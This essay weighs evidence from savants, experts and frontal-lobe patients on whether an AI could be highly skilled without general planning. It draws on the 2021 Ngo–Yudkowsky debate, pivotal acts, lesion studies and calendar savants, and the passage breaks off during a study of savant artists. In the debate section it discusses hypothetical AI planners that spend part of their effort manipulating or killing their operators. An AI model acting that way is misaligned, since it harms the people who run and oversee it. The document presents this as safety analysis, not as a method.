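# Human savants, experts and the general intelligence factor as evidence about narrowly capable AI

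## The question, and why human minds are brought into it

Human abilities can be very uneven. A person with savant syndrome has an outstanding skill, in music or calendar calculation for instance, together with a developmental or cognitive disability. An expert may be ordinary outside the one field they have practised for years. Yet people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a tendency psychologists summarise in a single statistical dimension called the general factor, or g. Both facts are used in arguments about whether an AI could be good enough at one task to change the world while lacking the general planning that would make it dangerous. General planning means choosing, ordering and revising steps towards a goal in unfamiliar, open-ended situations. The dispute is over whether skill and general planning can dissociate in a machine, meaning that one is strong or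 intact while the other is weak or lost, and over what people can teach us about that.

The clearest record of the question is a written conversation between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, held over two long sessions on Discord in September 2021. Ngo had left a PhD that year to research AI governance at OpenAI, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Yudkowsky was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They kept returning to mathematics. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everybody. He pictured training a system to prove theorems, perhaps by having one part set problems for another to solve, and thought it could become far better at this than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky at first took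 him to mean a shallow prover with a huge stock of memorised proof patterns and a deep search. Ngo meant a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than people do, but perhaps understands only mathematics, or mathematics and a few other sciences.

Yudkowsky had already used an analogy to argue that such a mind is unlikely. Suppose someone wants a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. Leaving blue cars out of the training will not achieve this, because paint has almost nothing to do with driving, and the patterns the training finds for red cars will be very close to those for blue ones. Yudkowsky thought that proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating other people have much more in common than they appear to, since human mathematicians reuse reasoning that was first used for tools and for dealing with other humans. As a hint of this, he noted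 that people can design cars even though they have no "Car Design Cortex" alongside their visual and cerebellar cortices.

The analogy assumes that theorem proving differs from general planning as little as driving a red car differs from driving a blue one. Ngo doubted this, and nobody has shown it. Yudkowsky more or less admitted that he could not show it in conversation, having failed to explain the shared structure to others before. He argued instead that people who do not know what two abilities are made of will predictably imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance of the mechanisms can also make people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

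### Pivotal acts, weak and otherwise

The discussion of mathematicians and cars is about a problem of strategy. Yudkowsky expected that once AI could reach dangerously superhuman levels, there would be, at best, between three months and two years in which only a few groups had it. After that too many would have it, and one of them would destroy the world. On this view, somebody has to use an early system to prevent that. A pivotal act is an action that ends the period in which someone could build an AI that destroys humanity. Yudkowsky's usual example is building self-replicating nanotechnology that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He does not propose doing this, but uses it to show roughly how much power a real pivotal act would take. A weak pivotal act is one that an AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out. These requirements are in tension, because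 the system must be weak enough to be safe, yet the act must be beyond what people can do without it, or they could do it now. The term is also easy to apply too broadly. An AI that only speeds up mathematics, or makes its owners rich, has not performed a pivotal act. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post, says that most people picked up the term from context after the 2021 conversations came out, without reading the definition.

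If an AI can have a particular skill without general planning ability, a weak pivotal act may be available. A developer could build such a system, use it for the decisive piece of work, and never have to control a dangerous mind. If the skill always comes with general planning, any system able to do the work is dangerous, and the developer has to solve the control problem first. This is why Yudkowsky took the proposal of a mathematics-only mind seriously. He told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would turn to that line of research at once, but he knew of no such theorem.

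Yudkowsky later wrote that weak pivotal acts do not exist, and that there is no reason they should. Andrew Critch quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and agrees with it, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about what to do next. Instead of a single act by a single laboratory, Critch would prefer a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each bring about part of the change. He does not predict that the coordination would succeed. But if the change can come in pieces, a limited system might be useful without making the whole change alone, so it would have to do rather less than in Yudkowsky's version.

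### Possible, likely and safe

Three claims are easily confused here: that a mind with great skill and little general planning is possible, that present training methods are likely to produce one, and that it would be safe to use. A person can accept that such a mind is possible and still doubt that it is likely or safe, which was roughly Yudkowsky's position.

Yudkowsky readily granted that lopsided minds can exist. He said that his model of intelligence ruled out very little, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future one could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. In principle, one could even build an AI that drives red cars but is helpless with blue ones. He also said that a superhuman prover of formal theorems with no wider agency would plausibly be much easier to build than other powerful systems. He imagined a neural network supplying the intuitions and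 an outer search program, like that of DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero, directing the search. So anyone who cites a human savant to show him that lopsided minds can exist is arguing for something he already accepts.

Yudkowsky was largely concerned with which kind of solution training would find first. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors, and they keep whatever works. Hard problems contain many subproblems. Yudkowsky thought a search would usually find one coherent set of patterns that handles all the subproblems before it found a separate solution for each, and that such patterns carry over to tasks nobody trained for. He allowed that they would probably carry over more slowly from theorem proving than from most tasks. The tasks that worried him were the profitable ones and those that might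 save the world.

Ngo thought that training produces what it rewards and little else. Evolution rewarded people for surviving in a harsh environment and for gaining power over one another, and it passed on so little knowledge in the genome that every child has to learn about the world afresh. A network that learns to answer questions is under none of these pressures. He described an AI scientist that reasons well for hours or days but forgets what it is doing if left running for a month, because nobody trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky replied, citing the figures from memory, that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and could then handle about 4,000. The tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo. It is some evidence that abilities can extend beyond the conditions they were trained in, though handling a longer text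 is much less than keeping a project going for a month.

Both also drew conclusions from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. Ngo thought it could do a range of reasoning tasks with hardly any agency, which made it a small piece of evidence that reasoning and agency can be separated. Yudkowsky thought it had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns, and he did not expect adding layers alone to turn these into general intelligence. He also took GPT-3 as evidence for his side of an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for each domain, and Ngo agreed on this point. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which Ngo wrote afterwards, starts from the observation that several of AI's "grand challenges", including chess, were met by systems much less general than people had thought necessary. People have therefore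 often been wrong about which tasks need a general mind, but this does not settle whether a pivotal act needs one.

A system with no ambitions of its own can still produce something dangerous. Ngo proposed a planner that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal and writes out a plan, without acting on it. Yudkowsky thought this might be somewhat safer than a system that acts. But if the user describes the real world and calls it hypothetical, the same system, with no internal change, is planning for the real world. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who moderated, argued that any plan that will reliably force events into a narrow range of outcomes must include ways of getting round obstacles, whoever or whatever wrote it. Ngo wondered whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who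 would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanotechnology is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators.

This objection concerns systems that make plans. It might not apply to an AI that does only mathematics and outputs nothing but proofs for another program to check. Yudkowsky's complaint about such an AI was mostly that he could find no use for it. The safety of an AI with uneven abilities therefore depends on what people ask it to do as well as on which abilities it lacks.

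### The two arguments from human minds

Neither man argued from savants. Ngo argued from people in general. He wrote that growing up in different cultures makes people much more or less inclined to pursue goals by planning, so early AIs might also differ greatly from Yudkowsky's picture of a powerful planner. But in his summary of the first session, he warned that our poor understanding of intelligence makes it easy to assume that traits which occur together in humans will also occur together in AIs. Yudkowsky cited the mathematician John von Neumann, whose achievements, he said, were not those of a specialist who devoted all his intelligence to mathematics and science and never formed an opinion about politics.

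Others have made the comparison directly. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the word "savant" for AI systems, present chatbots among them, that far exceed people at some things and fall well below them at others, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take over the idea and extend it. In *Are superhuman savants real*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor reasoned that if a genetic quirk or a brain injury can produce such abilities, people have no good intuition for which possible minds lie close together. That is a direct challenge to the analogy of the cars, which depends on just such an intuition. (Another contributor had looked into some cases and thought that the savants had simply practised a great deal.)

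Set out in premises, the argument from human cases goes like this:

1. Some people combine exceptional skill with limited general planning.
2. What makes this possible is not peculiar to human brains.
3. A world-altering task needs only skill of that kind.

It would follow only that a machine with limited general planning could carry out a world-altering task. We would need a further premise about training to conclude that developers are likely to get such a machine, and we would need to know that the danger lies only in general planning to conclude that it would be safe.

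The opposing argument starts from g:

1. Across people, mental abilities go together.
2. They go together because they have a common source.
3. A machine that performs strongly on a hard task must have acquired that source, or something that does the same job.

If so, strong performance on the hard task comes with the other abilities, including general planning. The car analogy is similar, though Yudkowsky drew on the history of our species, in which selection for making handaxes and scheming eventually led to nuclear power, whereas g describes differences between living people.

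The opening premises of the two arguments can both be true, because a tendency across millions of people leaves room for exceptions. Savants are evidence about what can happen and correlated test scores about what usually happens, so the argument from g belongs mainly with the claim about likelihood. But the test scores are evidence only about what is usual among humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel stress that doing well on IQ-type puzzles may go with some wider ability in humans, but a language model that scores above the human average on them has not thereby shown the same breadth. Their objection seems right, but anyone who dismisses g for this reason has to be equally careful with the evidence from savants, who are also human.

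Studies of savants, and of patients who lose the ability to plan after brain damage but keep other abilities, can help show whether some people really combine exceptional skill with limited general planning. Belonging to either group is not enough to establish that someone does. Savant syndrome, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe it, requires a cognitive or developmental disability, which need not affect planning, and a patient may have learned a skill years before the injury, with planning intact. Experts are not examples of the combination, because someone who is ordinary outside their field still has an ordinary person's considerable ability to plan. They can help show how far skill in one field spreads to others, and how much a difficult job draws on abilities from outside the field. The correlations between test scores bear on the argument from g, but whether a common source explains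 them is a separate question.

Studies of people alone cannot rule out that lopsided minds have a cause peculiar to human brains, but they can at least show how the lopsidedness came about. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked why the research ability of narrow AI should stall in the small gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, given how similar their brains are. Yudkowsky guessed that it would stall below both. He also regretted his choice of example, because the stereotypical village idiot is often "a damaged general intelligence with particular gears missing". The same worry applies to savants and patients. If their abilities are what remains when part of a general mind fails, they are weak evidence about whether anyone could build those abilities without the rest of the mind.

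Human cases give the least support to the claim that a world-altering task needs only skill. Nobody has ever performed a pivotal act, so the nearest comparison is with lesser achievements such as scientific discovery. Yudkowsky held that even science requires planning, because someone has to think up the experiments.

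## Planning ability, and people who lose it while keeping other abilities

Psychologists class planning, inhibition and switching between tasks as executive functions, the processes that control thought and action. They usually measure planning with a puzzle such as the Tower of London, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice published in 1982. Three coloured balls sit on three pegs of different heights, and the person has to copy a pictured arrangement by moving one ball at a time, in as few moves as possible. The older Tower of Hanoi uses discs of different sizes, and no disc may rest on a smaller one. In both puzzles, the move that looks best at first often blocks a later one, so it helps to work out the sequence before starting.

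A tower puzzle tests whether someone can put steps in order. General planning also includes deciding what to do and when to change course, but in a tower puzzle the examiner sets the goal and says when to begin, and the pieces stay in view as a reminder. During a working day, people have several goals at once, and often nothing in view reminds them of the next one. A person might solve every tower problem and still spend a whole morning at work on the first letter in a pile.

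Shallice and Paul Burgess built two tests around this difficulty. In the Six Element test, the person divides fifteen minutes between six tasks, switching whenever they like but keeping to some rules about order and timing. In the Multiple Errands Test, the person works through a list of errands in a street of shops, also following rules. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) used the Hotel Task, a descendant of the Six Element test. The person sits at a desk with five jobs from a hotel office, such as making up bills and sorting coins for charity. They have fifteen minutes, which is too short to finish the jobs, and are told to try at least some of each. They must also press a button to open the garage doors at six minutes and close them at twelve, and the clock is covered, so they have to remember to check it. The score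 depends on how far they stray from the ideal three minutes per job. None of the jobs is hard, but the person has to keep leaving one for another without a prompt.

Burgess, Alderman and Forbes (2006), in *The case for the development and use of “ecologically valid” measures*, argued for tests like these, which resemble situations patients meet in life. Tranel, in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found that patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes did badly on errands in a shopping mall, but doubted that such tests add enough to a diagnosis to justify routine use. The tests are also awkward to run in a hospital. Occupational therapists are advised to watch patients do everyday tasks in real settings, and Goodchild, Fleming and Copley (2025), in *Cognitive assessment in acute care following traumatic brain injury*,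 look for substitutes that suit an acute ward. *Revision of the Multiple Errands Test–Home (MET-Home)* (2025) changes two of the fourteen items in a version of the errands test for people's own homes.

### Patients who pass the tests and cannot run their lives

Doctors overlooked planning failures long before there were tower puzzles. In 1848 a blasting accident sent an iron bar through the front of the brain of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. His employers would not give him his job back because his mind had changed so much. Yet Henry Bigelow of Harvard, who examined him, reported him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) recounts that 11 of the 14 mentions of Gage in American medical journals before 1868 followed Bigelow, and that none of the 14 described a change in behaviour. In 1868 Gage's doctor,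 John Harlow, published a fuller account, in which Gage made many plans and dropped each one as soon as he had arranged it.

The best-known modern case is patient EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. EVR was a successful 35-year-old accountant and comptroller when doctors investigating a change in his personality found a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, and he went back to work after three months. He then left his job to go into a building partnership with a former colleague whom the firm had dismissed, and lost all his savings. Several later employers fired him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a second marriage failed too. He spent some entire days shaving and washing his hair. He compared brands, prices and ways to pay before buying even small items, and he would not part with five broken television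 sets or his dead houseplants.

None of this showed in his test scores. Two years after the operation he had a verbal IQ of 120 and a performance IQ of 108 on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, where the average is 100, and a score of 140 on the companion memory scale. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a standard test of executive function in which the person has to work out by trial and error whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and find the new rule each time it changes. EVR completed all six stages in 70 sorts. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional and suitable for psychotherapy. He could discuss the economy and financial matters, and gave sensible answers when examiners asked him to judge other people's dilemmas. Eslinger and Damasio thought that he still had the right patterns of behaviour from before his illness and could recall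 them when questioned, but that real situations did not trigger them.

EVR clearly lost some abilities while keeping others, but it is less clear that he lost the ability to plan. His lateness and disorganisation fit a loss of planning. Trusting the wrong partner and hoarding newspapers look more like failures of judgement, and Loring and Meador group him with patients whose main change is in personality, rather than with those who have difficulty generating hypotheses and shifting between rules.

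*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) gives more direct evidence on planning. It describes three people whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a variety of other frontal lobe tests. But all three had severe trouble with two tests in which they had to carry out several fairly simple, open-ended tasks over 15 to 30 minutes. They typically stayed too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as causes. They argued that the patients formed intentions normally but could not recall them after a delay unless something in front of them served as a reminder. This would explain why a patient can pass a tower puzzle, where the reminder is always present.

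Other patients seem to have the opposite problem and act on nearly every signal. The French neurologist François Lhermitte took two people with damage to the left frontal lobe to a buffet. One, an engineer, helped himself to food. The other, who had worked as a domestic servant, unstacked the chairs, set out the glasses and offered to serve Lhermitte. Both believed they were acting of their own accord. They had kept their learned habits but took their goals from their surroundings. They are weaker examples of a clean dissociation than EVR, because patients who behave like this tend to have impaired memory and intelligence as well.

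Frontal damage does not always have such effects. Patient KM fractured his skull at 16 and developed severe epilepsy, with violent and careless behaviour. When KM was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes. KM's measured IQ rose from 83 to 94, though some of the rise may be because he took a different form of the test, and his temper improved. He joined the army, found work easily after his discharge and handled his own money. The tissue Penfield removed was already diseased and may have been disrupting the rest of the brain. Even so, a scan alone is not enough to conclude that a person has lost the ability to plan.

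### Whether lost fluid intelligence explains it

In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) argued that whether a patient like EVR, who has lost the ability to run his life, seems to have kept his general intelligence depends on which intelligence test one uses. Much of the Wechsler scale tests crystallized intelligence, the use of stored knowledge such as the meanings of words, which a brain injury in adulthood may leave intact. Conventional tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, use unfamiliar material. When Duncan and his co-workers gave these tests to patients with superior Wechsler IQs, the patients scored 20 to 60 points below those IQs.

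If that is typical, the patients are evidence for the other side of the dispute. Tests of fluid intelligence are more closely related to g than any other tests, so the patients would have lost a large part of their general ability along with planning, and kept only what they had already learned. John Duncan concluded roughly this, and proposed that g may largely reflect frontal lobe function. *Binet's Error* describes a task he devised to show the connection. People watch a rapid series of pairs of letters and digits and report the letters on one side until a cue signals a switch to the other. They may understand and remember the instructions but still fail to follow them. Duncan calls this goal neglect, and patients with frontal damage show it too.

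In a 2010 study, Roca and colleagues, including Duncan, tested how far the objection holds. They gave the Culture Fair, a fluid intelligence test made of geometrical problems, to 44 patients with frontal damage and 33 healthy people. Both groups had an estimated IQ of about 110 before the patients' injuries, but the patients now averaged 91 on the Culture Fair and the healthy people 104. The researchers then used the relation between Culture Fair scores and scores on each executive test to check whether patients did worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. If the difference disappears, the loss of fluid intelligence is enough to explain it. A smaller group of 21 patients and 25 new controls took most of the tests, including the Hotel Task.

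| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Difference remains at equal fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Verbal fluency (words starting with F, A or S, a minute for each letter) | 34.1 | 42.1 | No |
| Iowa Gambling Task (safe minus risky choices) | −1.2 | 13.8 | No |
| Hotel Task (seconds away from the ideal division of time) | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Proverbs (explaining three of them, out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
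| Hayling (ending sentences with an unrelated word, out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Go–no go (withholding a tap, out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Faux Pas (spotting social blunders in stories, out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |

So Duncan's objection holds for card sorting, which clinicians had long treated as a test of planning among other things, but not for the Hotel Task. Roca's team suggested that the tasks with a remaining deficit all require people to switch away from what they are doing, or from the obvious way of seeing it. In the Hotel Task, they must leave a job unfinished to have time for the others. The patients with the largest unexplained deficits tended to have more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe, though a sample of 21 patients is only weak evidence of a link.

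Some of the deficit that remains on the Hotel Task after adjusting for fluid intelligence could still be lost fluid intelligence, because no single test measures it perfectly and adjusting for an imperfect measure removes only part of its influence. But the same adjustment was enough to remove the difference in card sorting. The pattern has also recurred in other conditions. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in euthymic Bipolar Disorder* reports that fluid intelligence accounts for patients' deficits in card sorting and verbal fluency, but not in the Hotel Task. *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2013) extended the distinction to a disease that gradually destroys the frontal lobes, and *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* (Goitia, Bruno and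 colleagues, 2020) summarised it across several disorders. Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers.

The 2010 result for verbal fluency was borderline (P = 0.07), and others dispute it. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, a 2018 lesion study, patients with frontal damage still produced far fewer words than healthy people after the same kind of adjustment for fluid intelligence. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex*, from 2020, also concludes that fluency involves more than fluid intelligence. These findings do not affect the Hotel result, but they further weaken Duncan's side because they add verbal fluency to the abilities that an injury can damage separately.

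Researchers also have not settled which brain regions fluid intelligence depends on. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* notes that Tranel and colleagues found no link between frontal damage and poor scores on the Wechsler scale's test of abstract patterns, and that later work pointed to a network across the frontal and parietal lobes. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave patients a harder test of patterns and found poor performance largely in those with right frontal damage, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*. Roca's team traced the deficits that fluid intelligence does not explain to the same side of the brain, so the location of damage does not yet clearly separate the two losses.

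The question remains open for EVR. His Wechsler scores cannot resolve Duncan's objection. His card sorting is some evidence that his fluid intelligence was intact, because people with low fluid intelligence made many more errors on that test in the 2010 data. The Hotel result is better evidence that the ability to manage several open-ended jobs can be impaired for reasons other than low fluid intelligence. But it is a difference between group averages, so it does not show that any one patient kept excellent reasoning and lost only this ability.

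### Single and double dissociations

EVR and the patients of Shallice and Burgess show dissociations in one direction only, or single dissociations. A single dissociation does not prove that two abilities are separate in the brain. If planning and bookkeeping used the same mental resource but planning needed more of it, moderate damage would ruin planning and spare bookkeeping, just as a bad knee can stop someone running but not walking.

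In a double dissociation, one person loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. This rules out the simple explanation that planning fails only because it is harder, since planning cannot be both harder and easier than bookkeeping. The reverse case for planning would be someone who manages a set of errands well but fails a supposedly simpler executive test. In *Strategy application disorder*, Burgess (2000) reported striking dissociations between tests of multitasking and both card sorting and verbal fluency, and took them to show that executive functions divide into at least some separate parts. Roca's team thought strong double dissociations between executive functions were the exception.

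Even when some patients lose one ability and others lose another, it does not follow that each ability has its own module, a component of the mind dedicated to that job. Neuropsychologists have often inferred that it does, but Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, used an artificial neural network to show that the inference fails, with reading as his example. Some patients with brain damage read concrete words such as "table" much better than abstract ones such as "truth", and at least one, CAV, read abstract words better. It would be natural to infer from these patients that the brain has a module for each type of word.

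Plaut's network had no such modules. It took in a word's spelling and produced its meaning as a pattern across units that each stood for a feature of meaning. One set of connections ran forward from spelling to meaning. Another ran from the meaning units to a group of "clean-up" units and back. If the forward connections produced a roughly correct meaning, this loop pulled it towards the nearest meaning the network had learned, a stable pattern called an attractor. Plaut trained the network on concrete and abstract words together. The important difference between them in training was that concrete words had more features of meaning.

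That difference was enough to produce opposite impairments. The many features of a concrete word support one another, so the loop can restore its meaning when it arrives incomplete. An abstract word has fewer features, so it depends more on the forward connections getting the meaning right. When Plaut damaged the forward connections, the network's initial output became less accurate, and reading of abstract words suffered most because the loop corrected more of the concrete ones. Concrete words suffered most when he damaged the loop, since they had relied on it more. McClelland and Lupyan point out in *Commentary on Thomas* that, by standard reasoning, these results would wrongly suggest separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

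Random damage to either set of connections could also produce either deficit by chance, depending on which connections it destroyed. A double dissociation needs only one patient with the reverse pattern, so a researcher who searches long enough may find such a patient by luck. Juola and Plunkett made this point in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) with a simpler network that had only one route from input to output. After damage, its performance followed a bell curve, and the extremes looked like double dissociations.

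The forward connections and the loop in Plaut's network did different work, though, and the usual pattern of deficits revealed a division of labour between types of processing rather than types of word. A reliable double dissociation therefore supports the claim that two abilities depend to different degrees on different parts of a system. Chater concluded that researchers cannot, as a general rule, infer the structure of the mind from double dissociations, and have to judge each case along with other evidence. Double dissociations also show little about learning. Plaut's network learned both types of word at once with the same connections, so damaging it could not show how it would have developed if he had trained it on only one type.

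### Keeping a skill and acquiring one

The evidence from patients is limited by the same problem, because EVR and the patients of Shallice and Burgess acquired their skills before their brain damage. They show that a skill can survive the loss of planning ability, but not that anyone could acquire it without planning. Learning a profession takes years of deciding what to study next and coming back to unfinished work. A teacher or an employer can take over some of that, but nobody knows how much EVR would have needed to do for himself.

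People whose brains were damaged in infancy are better evidence about how abilities are acquired. Loring and Meador describe two of them. A vehicle ran over patient A when she was 15 months old, damaging both frontal lobes, and she seemed to recover within days. Surgeons removed a tumour from patient B's right frontal lobe at three months. As adults, neither could hold down a job. Both stole, assaulted people and neglected their children. EVR, whose brain damage came in adulthood, could still say what a person ought to do in a social situation. These two could not, presumably because the early damage had prevented them from learning it.

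These are only two people, and what they lacked was social knowledge, which may depend directly on the damaged regions rather than on planning. Neither was known for an exceptional skill. The most important case would be someone who never planned well but still became outstanding at something, and finding one would mean giving tests of executive function to people with savant syndrome.

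## Savant syndrome: how isolated the skills are

The London doctor John Langdon Down wrote in 1887 about people who had low intelligence and one outstanding ability. Researchers later extended the word "savant" to people of average or higher intelligence who have a disability such as autism, so some savants would not score low on an intelligence test. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert sorted savants' skills into three grades. Splinter skills are narrow feats such as memorising car number plates. Talented savants have a more extensive ability that stands out against the rest of what they can do, though many other people may be equally good at it. Treffert (2014) reserved "prodigious" for skills that would make anyone without a disability a prodigy or a genius. The argument from human cases depends on exceptional skill, which only prodigious savants clearly have.

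The skills usually fall into five areas, according to *Explaining and inducing savant skills*: art, music, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial work. An exceptional memory often goes with them. Most of these areas follow regular patterns. Calendars repeat in fixed cycles, and every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Music in a key also has a regular structure, and savant musicians remember it better than music without one. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* describes savants as people who master such rules and do more than memorise. For example, a calendar calculator may be able to work backwards and list the years in which March begins on a Friday. Drawing fits this description less well, although perspective has rules too. A child can also practise any of these skills alone, with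 little equipment, and can often tell at once whether the result is right.

### How common savant skills are

Estimates of how many autistic people have such a skill run from about 10% to more than 60%. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) compares the main studies, which counted different things. The most quoted figure comes from Bernard Rimland, who surveyed the parents of 540 autistic people by post about any special abilities. Just under 10% reported one. Rapin asked parents whether their child had an unusually well-developed memory, which is much more common than a prodigious one. Of those with "high-functioning" autistic children, 71% said yes.

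A 2009 study by Patricia Howlin and colleagues found exceptional skills in 39 of 137 autistic people, or 28.5%. The parents of 93 participants answered questions about skills, and the parents of 24 (about 26%) described an outstanding one. Wechsler intelligence scores were available for 87 participants, some of them the same people, and 23 did exceptionally well on at least one part of the test. Eight people qualified on both counts, so the total is 39 people, counting each once. Marsa (2016), in *Extraordinary minds*, reports the result as 39 of 93, or roughly 40%, but 93 is only the number of participants whose parents answered the questions. The true share could be somewhat higher than 28.5%, because some participants had only one of the two assessments. However, a high score on one part of an intelligence test is not what most people mean by a savant skill.

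Estimates of how many autistic people have a special skill vary widely, even between studies that use the same interview. Bölte and Poustka used a standard interview with parents and found a special skill in 13% of 254 autistic people. Meilleur and her co-workers used the same interview, also with a sample of 254, and found one in 62.6%. They included skills that people had since lost, but this explains little of the gap, since only about 5% had lost all their skills. Their participants also had a higher average IQ (87 against 73), which may explain some of the rest. *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences* (Daniel and Menashe, 2020) used the interview in a larger American sample and found a skill in 712 of 2,744 children (26%). All these figures depend heavily on what parents think is normal for a child's age, and none of them separates prodigious savants from the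 others.

### Naming the weekday

Calendar calculation is probably the easiest savant skill to break down into its parts. The savant hears a date, such as 6 June 1977, and names the day of the week, often within a few seconds.

An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date falls one weekday later each year, or two if a 29 February has come in between. A year can begin on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year, so there are only 14 different calendars. Over 28 years, a date moves forward 28 weekdays plus 7 for leap days, which is exactly five weeks. The calendar therefore repeats every 28 years, unless the period includes a century year that is not a leap year, such as 1900 or 2100. Over 400 years there are 97 leap days, so the shift is 497 days, or exactly 71 weeks, and the whole pattern repeats. There are also shortcuts within a year. Dates seven days apart share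 a weekday, and in an ordinary year October has the same layout as January.

Someone who wants the weekday of 6 June 2033 can subtract 28 years to get 6 June 2005, which fell on the same weekday. They may remember that this was a Monday. If they remember only that June 2005 began on a Wednesday, they can count forward five days from this "anchor" date. They can also avoid the arithmetic by memorising whole calendars.

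Kennedy and Squire, in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, used more than 1,500 dates to work out which of these methods two people relied on. DG, a boy of nine or ten, was right 82% of the time for the years 1993 to 1998, where guessing would give 14%. RN, a man in his thirties, was right 78% of the time for 1971 to 1999, but only 27% for 1900 to 1960. Both knew roughly the years of their own lives and a few on either side. Their answers did not become slower and less accurate further from anchor dates, as they should have if the two had been counting from those dates. Kennedy and Squire concluded that both had memorised the possible calendars. Neither seems to have noticed that the calendars repeat in a 28-year cycle, although RN's range included all 14 of them.

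DG was less rigid than RN. When DG heard the weekdays of two dates in a year, he could work out the weekdays of other dates in that year, and he got 78 of 79 right. RN got 11 of 60 right, little better than guessing. By 15, DG had lost interest in calendars, according to his father, and was memorising highway maps and the weather in various cities.

Other savants cover far too many years to have memorised them all. One, called Donny, can name the weekday of dates in any year from 1 to 9999. In *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*, Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012) tested whether eight calendar calculators' memory for dates reflected calendar rules. They read out lists of eight dates and asked the savants not to work out the weekdays. The savants later recalled an average of 5.9 dates from lists that all fell on the same weekday, and 3.9 from mixed lists. They recalled 6.3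 dates when the years were 28 apart, but only about 4 when they were 11 or 17 apart. They had no such advantage with a list of Easter Sundays, which depend on the moon. So these savants' memory for dates was organised by the structure of the calendar, even if few of them could state the rules. In earlier work, savants had remembered words no better than other people. Heavey and colleagues also cite brain scans by Richard Cowan and Chris Frith of an autistic calculator, in whom date questions and mental arithmetic produced similar activity in the parietal lobes. The scans cover only one person, but the result is what one would expect if he was doing arithmetic to find the weekdays.

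In *Calendrical calculation and intelligence*, O'Connor, Cowan and Samella (2000) tested ten calendar savants with IQs from 50 to 97. Those with higher IQs were more accurate and knew more of the calendar's regularities. Kennedy and Squire, relying on a 1984 study, state that calendar skill and intelligence are unrelated, and ten people are too few to settle the disagreement. If O'Connor and colleagues are right, the skill depends partly on general ability, though even someone with an IQ of 50 can acquire it.

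### Planning and control in savant artists

Unlike patients such as EVR, savants have usually had their skill since childhood. The most direct evidence on their executive functions comes from a study of nine autistic savant artists by a group at Goldsmiths in London. An independent examiner judged the artists' work good enough for entry to art school. Their IQs averaged about 84 and ranged from 55 to 114 on a test of patterns.

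Crane, Pring and colleagues (2011), in *Executive functions in savant artists with autism*, gave these artists two tests of executive function, design fluency and card sorting. In design fluency, the test closer to their skill, participants invent as many abstract patterns as possible in four minutes, without scribbling, repeating a pattern or drawing a real object. They then do it again with exactly four lines in each pattern. Two comparison groups of nine people without artistic talent took the same tests. One consisted of other autistic adults and the other almost entirely of adults with learning difficulties.

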